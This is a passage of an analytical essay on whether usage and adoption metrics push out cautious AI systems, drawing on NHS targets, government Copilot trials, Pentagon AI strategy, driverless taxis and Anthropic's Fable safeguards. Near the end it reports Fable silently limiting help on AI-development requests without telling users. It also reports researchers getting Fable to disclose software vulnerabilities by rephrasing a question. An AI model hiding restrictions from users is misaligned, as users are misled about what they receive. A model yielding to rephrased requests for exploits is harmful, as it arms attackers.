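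### Shorter waits than in Scotland

The best evidence that waits fell comes from a comparison with Scotland, which had the same health policy as England until 1999 and then chose not to adopt the English regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared changes in the two countries between 1997 and 2004. They estimate that the targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. Much of that difference arose because Scottish waits lengthened while English waits held steady or fell. English hospitals also admitted about 11% more patients for planned treatment than the Scottish trend would have predicted, so they didn't shorten waits just by turning people away.

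The targets also led to some manipulation of the waiting lists. When the share of patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, an average hospital treated about 40 more people in the next quarter. It also removed 14 more from the list and suspended eight more, which stopped their waiting time from being counted. Hospitals can have good reasons to remove or suspend patients, such as a patient moving away or being too ill for surgery, but those reasons should not become more common because a deadline is close.

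Propper and colleagues found no sign that the shorter waits came with worse care. Emergency admissions didn't fall, urgent cases didn't clearly wait longer, and hospitals under more pressure had no more deaths than others. However, these measures cover only people whom a hospital treated, so they would not include a patient who came off the waiting list without having the operation.

Propper and colleagues measured waits from the decision to admit a patient, so they would not have noticed if hospitals took longer to reach that decision. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England?* (2014) quotes a study of 2006 to 2009 which found that official waits fell drastically while the total wait did not, because patients spent longer having tests before they joined the official list. The targets were much tighter by then, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does suggest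 that hospitals eventually ran out of easier ways to comply.

Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons for the early success. Most people agreed that waits were too long, so staff may have worked harder for a goal they shared. The government announced several years of tightening targets in advance, which gave hospitals a reason to reorganise instead of making temporary fixes. The government also increased hospital funding. The estimates hold up after accounting for the extra money, but reorganising is easier when budgets are growing.

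### Four hours in the emergency department

A cautious doctor might want more time with an emergency patient than a target allows. From 2004, England required its hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and lowered the requirement to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target for the week owed about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. A medical student complained that managers who turned up as the deadline neared didn't care that a man was having a heart attack, as long as he left the department.

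*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) estimates how the pressure to meet the four-hour target affected patients. The researchers had no region without the target to compare with, so they used the distribution of how long patients stayed, which has a large spike just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the patients who left well before or well after the deadline, and used it to estimate how many would have left at each minute without the target. By this estimate, patients in the affected range left 21 minutes sooner on average, and those whom the target moved from after the deadline to before it left 59 minutes sooner.

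Comparing deaths on the two sides of the deadline would be misleading, because sicker patients tend to stay longer. If the target moves some of them to the early side, the death rate there rises even if nobody's care has changed. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate they would expect from the new mix of patients alone:

expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left in time anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients who would otherwise have stayed longer).

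Here ρ is the proportion who would have left in time without the target. Suppose ρ is 90%, and that 2.5% of this group die, compared with 5% of those who would have stayed longer. The expected death rate is then 2.75%, and any difference between that and the actual rate is the effect of the target.

Deaths within 30 days were about four per 1,000 patients, or 14%, lower than expected, and deaths within a year were about 3% lower. Hospitals also admitted 12% more of the affected patients to a ward but gave them no significant extra treatment there, so many of these admissions were apparently just a way to meet the deadline. The extra admissions raised the cost of inpatient care by about 5%. Even so, Gruber and colleagues estimate that the policy cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, close to the upper limit of what Britain usually considers good value.

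Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, seem to have saved the lives. The target cut waits most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, and their death rates fell most, but it raised their chance of admission no more than anyone else's. When wards were crowded, hospitals could make fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about as much as at other times.

The estimate assumes that hospitals didn't pick healthier patients to hurry through. Tests mostly supported this assumption. The hurried patients were similar in age to the others and had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The method can't detect harm to people outside the department, such as someone waiting for an ambulance that was queuing at the hospital. Despite this limitation, the study is strong evidence that a crude, widely gamed target can work better than professional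 discretion. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' own account of the research, urges the government to think carefully before changing the target.

### Choosing easy cases

Staff can also raise their results by choosing whom to serve, as in Donald Campbell's example of the employment office. Suppose a job-training centre has one place left. One applicant has an 80% chance of finding work without training and an 85% chance with it. Another has a 20% chance without it and a 45% chance with it. Training would help the second applicant five times as much, but a centre rewarded for the share of its trainees who find jobs does better to take the first.

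The US Job Training Partnership Act, which governed federal training programmes from 1983, linked rewards to results and so tempted centres to favour the most employable applicants. But in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber (1996) found that caseworkers at a centre in Texas favoured the least employable applicants despite the incentive. The caseworkers' commitment to those applicants worked against the performance targets, much as an engineer's commitment to caution might work against adoption targets.

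This outcome isn't necessarily good, because the hardest cases are not always the people who gain most from training. Propper and colleagues cite related work by Heckman for the point that rewards can draw public employees away from tasks that they value but that benefit society less. A count of placements is a bad guide to who should get a training place, but a caseworker's sympathy may also be a bad guide. The centre would need to estimate how each applicant would fare without training, which is much harder than counting placements.

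Surgeons face a similar temptation when hospitals publish death rates. If 2% of patients die, a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year expects two deaths, and a third death raises the published rate by half. The historian Jerry Muller argues that some surgeons respond by refusing complicated cases. Bevan and Hood call the evidence for this anecdotal, but note that the patients who might be refused are those who stand to gain most from surgery.

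### When a target does more good than harm

The four-hour target and the eye-clinic target both measured waiting, and hospitals distorted care to meet both. The results differed because waiting in an emergency department was itself dangerous, so most ways of shortening the wait also reduced the danger. New eye patients may also have benefited from shorter waits, but the hospital took the time from patients who needed follow-ups to protect their sight. A target is safer when what it measures is closely tied to the outcome, and when the work it displaces is less important or is also measured.

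HITECH's target was further from the outcome. Using electronic records helps a patient only if the software works and a clinician acts on what the records contain, and the government relied on a certificate to show that the software worked. Vendors knew what was in the certification test, so they could prepare for it. Bevan and Hood's main remedy is to keep the rules public but make the checks unpredictable. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on.

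Who keeps the records also matters. Ambulance services reported their own response times, and inspectors found the false ones largely because the reported times spiked at eight minutes, which real times don't do. Gruber and colleagues could test the four-hour target against death records, which an emergency department can't adjust to suit its figures. Bevan and Hood recommend regular data audits, and also in-person visits because staff may tell an inspector about things no indicator covers. In the 1990s, too many children died after heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary. Staff there were distressed by what was happening, and a visit might have revealed the problem sooner.

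### What carries over to AI funding

The certification cases apply to AI almost unchanged. Developers can tune a model to a published benchmark, as eClinicalWorks allegedly tuned its software to 16 codes, and they can do so by accident if the test questions end up in the training data. A certificate would also go out of date faster, since developers may update a model every few weeks. A funder could draw new test cases from its own work and repeat the test after each major update.

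The eye clinic's problem arises wherever a funder counts new cases and the same staff also have to check old ones. If a benefits office rewards the number of claims that an AI system completes, reviewing doubtful decisions takes staff time away from the work that is rewarded. The problem of easy cases also applies to AI systems. An assistant that receives only simple questions will have a high resolution rate, so a supplier that can influence which questions it receives has a reason to exclude the hard ones. The Practice Fusion case is relevant to any assistant that is free to its users because someone else pays to influence its recommendations.

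The success of the four-hour target is harder to apply to AI adoption. Delay harms emergency patients and can harm people waiting for a benefit payment, so a target for speed might help there even if it reduced caution somewhat. But using an AI system, unlike shortening emergency waits, is not good in itself. A government that pays departments to use AI is therefore following the model of HITECH rather than the four-hour target, and most of the benefit will depend on whether the systems work. The government will seldom have an outcome as clear as death to check this against. It could still create a comparison group, for example by choosing at random which departments get the money first, so that researchers don't have to rely on a poor match like the one in the HITECH study.

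The English schemes also provide little evidence about selection. A badly rated hospital could lose its managers, but the town still needed a hospital, so targets changed what hospitals did far more than which hospitals existed. A public body, by contrast, can drop an AI product when the contract ends. A cautious supplier could therefore face stronger pressure than any English hospital did, but the hospital evidence can't show how much stronger.

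## Users and hours saved as measures of government AI

Much of what governments publish about their own AI systems is user counts and staff estimates of time saved. A written rule at the US Department of Defense makes funding depend largely on these kinds of figures. In civilian agencies, the clearest recent reason for stopping a system was that it lacked a safeguard.

### The GenAI.mil user counts

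In December 2025 the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff and contractors commercial AI models for office work and other tasks. The platform started with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number of potential users at three million.

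The number of people who use GenAI.mil is less clear. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users. Early in July, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users. On 22 September, James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million did so nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that figure to a top official.

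These figures can't all be right, because a platform can't have more users in one week than it has had in total. Mazol may have repeated July's total. The 1.5 million "daily users" in June was probably the number of people who had ever tried the platform, since only a third as many used it almost daily three months later. The starting figure of 80,000 users is also doubtful. Constantin dates it to the platform's launch, but Mazol said it was the number of people in the department who used any generative AI when the second Trump administration began, nearly a year before the launch.

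A funding decision could easily depend on which users are counted. If a platform had to reach half of the workforce to be funded, GenAI.mil would qualify if the count included everyone who has tried it (1.7 million people, or 57%), but not if it included only those who use it nearly every day (half a million, or 17%).

Heavy use also worries the department. At the conference where Mazol spoke, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that a shortage of computing capacity "scares me" and that the department should match the size of its models to the work. That could favour a small, narrow system over a popular general one, though the reason would be to save computing capacity rather than to improve safety.

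### A funding rule based on usage

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January is unusually direct evidence that a system's survival can depend on an adoption metric. In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders Stanley's office to create metrics of "AI system usage and mission impact" for the department's AI projects. Decisions about future funding and "deprecation", or phasing a system out, will depend "principally" on these metrics.

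The strategy doesn't define mission impact, so it's unclear how a cautious system would score. A planning tool that refers doubtful cases to an officer could score well if the metric includes the harm done by bad advice, but it would score badly on both usage and impact if the metric counts plans produced.

The other measures in the strategy favour speed. Hegseth wants the department to treat adoption rates and cycle time (how quickly it can develop and update a system) as "decisive variables". Monthly reports on the main projects must focus on how fast teams deploy. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth giving Stanley's team 30 days to define the deployment metrics. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review, which gives units a reason to use it.

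Suppliers must be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, a requirement the strategy calls a "primary procurement criterion". That is enough time for some tests. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes ten minutes to mark, three people could finish in about a month. But 30 days is too short to learn how a planning tool performs over a six-month deployment.

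Hegseth also orders the removal of "blockers", in a sentence that lists data sharing, security authorisations, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Hegseth plainly wants more data sharing, so the sentence could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as long queues. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the obstacles. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, so its reading of the sentence could determine whether it waives testing requirements.

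The department has openly chosen to accept more risk in order to move faster. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and in a war, soldiers can die because a useful tool arrived late. But the usage metrics may reduce caution further than anyone chose.

The strategy is evidence that a rule exists, but it doesn't show what effects the rule has had. Harper's account of the September conference doesn't mention any system that lost its funding because of a low score or kept it because of a high one.

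### Twenty-six minutes a day

Britain's best-known figure for government AI is an impact metric, the time staff saved by using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that 20,000 employees in 12 organisations saved an average of 26 minutes a day during a trial from October to December 2024.

The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Respondents estimated their average daily time saving by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers used the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes, and then averaged the results. Over a working year, that average adds up to 13 days per person.

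Heavy Copilot users were more likely to answer the survey. Only 2% of the 7,115 respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive licence holders saved no time and the rest saved as much as the users who responded, the average for all licence holders would be about 21 minutes. The real average could be lower still if active users who didn't answer were less enthusiastic than those who did.

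The survey had no questions about errors or time spent checking output. Concerns about accuracy appear only in users' comments and focus groups, such as a human-resources employee's worry about mistakes in grievance cases. The Government Digital Service concluded that people had to oversee Copilot's work at all times, but it did not measure how long that took. It also could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

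Some of the caution in the trial came from users, and it lowered the measured benefit. Policy staff struggled to get Copilot to handle nuance, and some users held back because they doubted it was appropriate for their work. Professions like theirs, where satisfaction was low, also reported the smallest time savings.

### What the Department for Business and Trade counted

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, ran its own study of 1,000 licences. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked about individual tasks instead of an average day.

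| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on time | One estimate of daily savings from each of 7,115 people | A week's diary from each of 300 people, covering 1,424 tasks |
| Unused output and extra tasks | No separate deduction | Counted as time lost |
| Errors | Users' comments | A question about false information, and blind marking of test tasks |
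| Checking | Not measured | A question on whether it took more or less time than usual |
| Non-users | No comparison | Six interviewed and five observed doing test tasks |

Diarists recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The difference was the initial saving. If a diarist didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the researchers counted all the time spent as a loss. For example, half an hour spent generating an unused picture counted as minus 30 minutes.

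| Task | Average hours saved before deductions | After deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The deductions may be too harsh, since tasks that people do only because they have Copilot can still be worth doing. But the deductions show how much a figure for hours saved depends on how the evaluator counts extra work. The estimates also share a weakness with the cross-government survey, because both rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without Copilot.

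To check the diaries, the researchers watched 11 people do set tasks, with or without Copilot. A second analyst marked the results for accuracy and quality without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without it. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. In a spreadsheet task they were both slower and less accurate. With at most three people in each group, one weak participant could have produced any of these gaps.

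The Government Digital Service found that people saved 19 minutes on presentations but that few used Copilot for them, and suggested that more training could produce further savings. A department that followed this advice might increase both its Copilot use and its reported hours saved, even though the only graded presentation work, from a tiny sample, was produced quickly but was wrong.

The answers about checking are hard to interpret. Diarists spent less time than usual checking 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot, and more time than usual checking 30% of presentations. Quicker checks could mean that the emails had fewer mistakes or that people read them less carefully. Some interviewees said they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. In the diaries, 22% of respondents had noticed false or misleading information presented as fact. Another 43% had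 not, but that group would include people who missed an error. Most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

Usage records give another reason to doubt large savings, at least in this department. Licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, slightly more than one a day. If each action saved six minutes, the figure Microsoft has used for its dashboard, they would have saved about seven minutes a day. To save 26 minutes a day, they would have needed to save about 23 minutes per action, which is plausible for a long document but not for an email, where diarists saved about 12. The department warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments, and staff elsewhere may have used Copilot more.

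The researchers found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and the non-users they interviewed had noticed no improvement in their colleagues' productivity. This does not show that Copilot had no effect. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so the researchers collected little data on it, and they had no measurements from before the pilot. Some 72% of users were satisfied with Copilot, and neurodiverse staff were especially likely to recommend it, a benefit that an average of hours saved would not show.

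A trial at the Department for Work and Pensions did compare users with non-users. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports that users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. But the department did not allocate licences at random or collect baseline data on staff, so people who were already happier with their work may have been more likely to get one. The ratings were also self-reported, like the 26-minute figure.

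### Adoption and safeguards in M-25-21

Most of the US government follows AI rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), mainly those in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The memorandum requires large agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers to responsible AI use, and every agency to appoint a chief AI officer to promote adoption. But it sets no target for the number of users, and it requires agencies to compare the benefits of riskier systems with those of their existing processes.

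Those riskier systems are "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Before deploying one, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it. Once it is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must have access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop it.

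There are two main exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, and the officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer also promotes AI adoption, which creates a conflict of interest. OMB limits this conflict by requiring the officer to justify each waiver in writing, report it within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary.

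The memorandum doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. The Defense Department also doesn't have to publish the inventory of AI uses that the memorandum requires, so the public can't use one to see which of the department's systems count as high-impact.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that M-25-21 resembles the Biden administration's guidance but leaves more to each agency, which makes consistent implementation harder. OMB's later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), added requirements for contracts to buy language models. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and create a way for staff to report outputs that violate the administration's principles on bias. These reports could become a guardrail metric, but only for the bias the principles describe, so they might not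 cover a wrong answer about someone's benefits.

Agencies report their AI uses in annual inventories. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires consolidated information about some widely used commercial AI. These records list uses of AI, not the number of people who rely on them.

Some agencies collect much more data. David Shive, an official at the General Services Administration, said in a discussion reported by MeriTalk that the agency tracks its token consumption and can connect AI use to time saved and service quality. When asked how to judge projects once cheap pilot prices end, he replied, "I don't have all the answers, but I have all the telemetry." Measuring service quality could show the value of a cautious system if the agency gives that measure enough weight.

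### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the safeguards for high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 of them did or failed to do.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired another four or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of federal standards, and NASA said it had removed such uses, but neither named a system. These agencies treated a lack of safeguards as a reason to stop a system, which favors cautious deployments.

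Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some tools. The Department of Energy, for example, had applied it to Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio at one of its laboratories, but removed it from both in April, which exempted them from the requirements. The change may be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency that wanted to keep a popular tool without completing the safeguards would also remove the label. Determining which explanation is right would require a record of what staff used the tools for.

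Documented compliance was also incomplete. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed an independent review as unfinished. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs. If an agency can miss the deadline without consequences, the rule puts little pressure on its systems.

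Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common and would be worth watching.

### Why public AI tools closed or expanded

The public explanations for these changes are often too brief to show what decided them.

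| System | What happened | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Added ChatGPT and Grok to Gemini | The Pentagon wants the latest commercial models in everyday use |
| Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade | Some staff lost their licences after the pilot | The pilot had ended |
| Four high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs | Retired or moved back before deployment | The department said it had complied with OMB's requirements |
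| A high-impact pilot at the State Department | Listed as retired | None; a spokesperson said no AI uses had been decommissioned |

Officials planned GenAI.mil's expansion before the platform had much usage to reward. Their strategy had already made it a priority and called for the newest models when it was a month old. GenAI.mil is still the best candidate for a system that grew because of its usage, since officials publicise how many people use it and the strategy ties funding to use.

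Competition from another product probably mattered more for the "homebrew, bespoke models" that, according to Mazol, the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had built earlier. Mazol contrasted their small audience with that of the commercial models on GenAI.mil. Harper doesn't report whether the older models were shut down or gave more cautious answers, so this isn't evidence that caution put them at a disadvantage.

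The British licences are a small counterexample, because the Department for Business and Trade ended its Copilot pilot on schedule even though many staff used the tool, liked it and were disappointed to lose it. The department was still assessing value for money when it published its evaluation, so cost may have affected what it did next.

FedScoop gives no usage or cost figures for the four systems at Veterans Affairs. Their withdrawal shows that a safeguard rule can remove systems, but popularity may still have influenced which ones the department worked hardest to save. Testing this would require each system's usage before the deadline and the cost of bringing it into compliance.

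### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also reject a supplier's caution directly, without relying on a metric. Hegseth's strategy tells the department to use models without supplier restrictions "that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

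The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. This is a serious concern for a military buyer, which needs to know that a system will work in an emergency and may reasonably think that Congress and the courts, rather than a vendor, should set the limits on its use. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and the law may not yet prohibit a use that would cause serious harm. A company can also refuse to sell for some purposes without threatening anyone's security.

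In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

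Claude could have had the highest usage in the Pentagon and still received the designation, so this was not selection by usage, even though a supplier with tighter limits lost ground while less restrictive ones gained an audience of millions. Because the decision was explicit, Anthropic could challenge it in court, whereas a supplier that loses funding because of a low usage score may never learn that its caution was the cause. The decision also did not bind every federal buyer, since the General Services Administration signed its new agreement for Claude that same autumn.

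## Conditions under which cautious systems survive

Selection can favour cautious systems even if nobody in charge values caution, because a careless product can lose its licence or its customers, and one such loss may set it back more than years of caution would. This is the best argument against the idea that usage metrics select against cautious systems. Suppose a careless system completes 100 units of work a year and a careful one completes 92, but the careless system has a one-in-ten chance each year of a failure that shuts it down permanently. After eight years, the careless system has a 43% chance of still running, so its expected output is 43 units a year, compared with 92 for the careful system.

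The argument holds only if someone notices the failure and has the power to act on it. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, partly because of inadequate risk controls. Gartner did not publish how it derived the figure, and it also blamed rising costs and unclear value. Driverless taxis offer firmer evidence, because one company lost its permit while a rival that expanded more gradually kept growing.

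### The end of Cruise's driverless taxis

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise's staff met regulators and played them a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video and that the staff, who knew about the dragging, did not mention it aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations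 across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November.

Cruise paid small fines: $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report, and $112,500 to a California commission. Fortune reported in 2024 that the injured woman had received between $8 million and $12 million. Together, these payments were less than 0.2% of the $10 billion or more that General Motors had spent on Cruise when it stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Losing the permit did far more harm, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers without a driver, however many people wanted a ride.

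General Motors said it ended the funding because of the time and money needed to expand and because competition had grown. The crash made both problems worse, but a more patient company might have carried on. It is also unclear how much a metric contributed to Cruise's carelessness. *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (Mickle, Metz and Lu, New York Times, 2023) reported that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. That fits the argument about adoption targets, although the worst mistake, saying nothing about the dragging, had more to do with protecting the company's reputation than with increasing the number of rides.

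### Waymo's gradual expansion

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 but did not open its San Francisco service to everyone until 2024. It tested freeway rides with its own employees for almost two years before offering them to the public in November 2025. With each delay, Waymo gave up rides that a bolder company might have sold.

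Waymo grew despite those delays. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from November 2026, reports that the service gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That is too few miles for a good comparison of deaths, because the US average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three would be typical over that distance.

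Waymo's caution has also failed at times. Several of its cars entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), one of the two recalls had no fix yet at the end of November.

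Waymo lost only its freeway service and kept its city rides, whereas Cruise had lost its entire service. Waymo had added freeways separately, after years of city driving, so the state could withdraw permission for them without closing the rest. Waymo also had not been caught hiding anything. However, this comparison covers only two companies, and Waymo had a richer owner and probably better technology. A careful company with a mediocre driving system might have run out of money before it could benefit from its record.

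### Reporting, licences and liability

Three kinds of law made the harm matter to the people making decisions about Cruise. Federal rules required companies to report serious crashes promptly, so two agencies could compare what Cruise had told each of them. Licensing allowed one of those agencies to stop the service without waiting for customers to leave. Liability law made Cruise bear the financial cost of the injury instead of the person it had hurt.

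The state needed licensing to act quickly on crash reports, and without those reports the department would have had to rely on a video shown over a bad connection. Liability alone looks like the weakest of the three here, since even a $12 million settlement was small next to Cruise's budget, but it matters more to a small company or one with many crashes.

Few AI deployments meet all three conditions. When a human-resources assistant gives a wrong answer about dismissal, there is no visible accident, and no rule requires the supplier to report the error. The employee may not find out for months, and would then have to prove that the answer caused the loss. An employer that discovers the error can drop the supplier, but the supplier's other customers will not hear about it. The premise that harm is missing from the metric is therefore much more likely to hold for office assistants than for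 taxis.

Frontier models moved somewhat closer to the taxi case in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model it had withheld because of its hacking ability. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw it (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). Sales resumed on 1 July. Fortune (2026) cites reports that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House.

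If those reports are right, a safeguard that was too weak caused the clearest interruption to Fable's sales. Fear of losing billions to a similar order could make other developers more careful too, a possibility Fortune raises about OpenAI. But the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use, so politics may have made it quicker to act. A developer that believes the order was political will learn to stay on good terms with officials rather than to test its safeguards.

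### What Fable's safeguards cost users

Anthropic is the best test of whether a cautious AI company can succeed commercially. It is a public benefit corporation, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, a result that needs explaining if the market simply selects against caution.

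Part of the explanation is that some of Fable's safeguards barely reduce measured usage. When Fable's filters flag a request, an older Claude model, Opus, can answer it. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable. In the others, the user still got a reply and Anthropic still had an active user. Sending a request to a weaker model reduces measured usage much less than refusing it, though people whose harmless requests are flagged get a worse answer than they paid for.

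A second safeguard restricted requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but at first Fable limited its help without telling users. After researchers complained, the company apologised and made the limits visible, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the filters (Fortune, 2026). People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked responses that left things out without saying so, but real customers were angry when they discovered that a product had done this to them. The episode was also awkward for a company that had built its identity on putting safety first, according to Fortune (2026).

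The third safeguard was probably the most expensive. Anthropic began keeping business customers' Fable data for 30 days to catch new kinds of attack and abuse spread across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the company promised not to train on the data or use it for anything besides safety, and that consumer plans already had a retention period. But even with these protections, a bank or hospital whose rules forbid suppliers to keep its data may be unable to use the product.

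In September, Anthropic announced a replacement that would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). More than 100 customers helped develop it, and until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention. The replacement reached public beta in November (Pogorelec, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026).

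Customers had evidently put enough commercial pressure on Anthropic to make it change the safeguard. For those who took the interim offer, Anthropic also gave up, for some weeks, the stored records it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. This design response reduced caution. But the permanent fix keeps the monitoring and changes only where the data is held. If it works, commercial pressure will have removed what customers objected to without losing the useful part of the safeguard.

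### What the S-1 can and can't show

In its IPO filing, Anthropic names several ways caution could reduce its sales. It states that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over use restrictions could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing also mentions data retention. Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings show that Anthropic thinks the losses are possible, but not that they would be large.

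The financial results allow a rough check. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to $17 billion, after growing by 144% the quarter before. The slowdown coincided with the first full quarter in which Fable, with its safeguards, was on sale.

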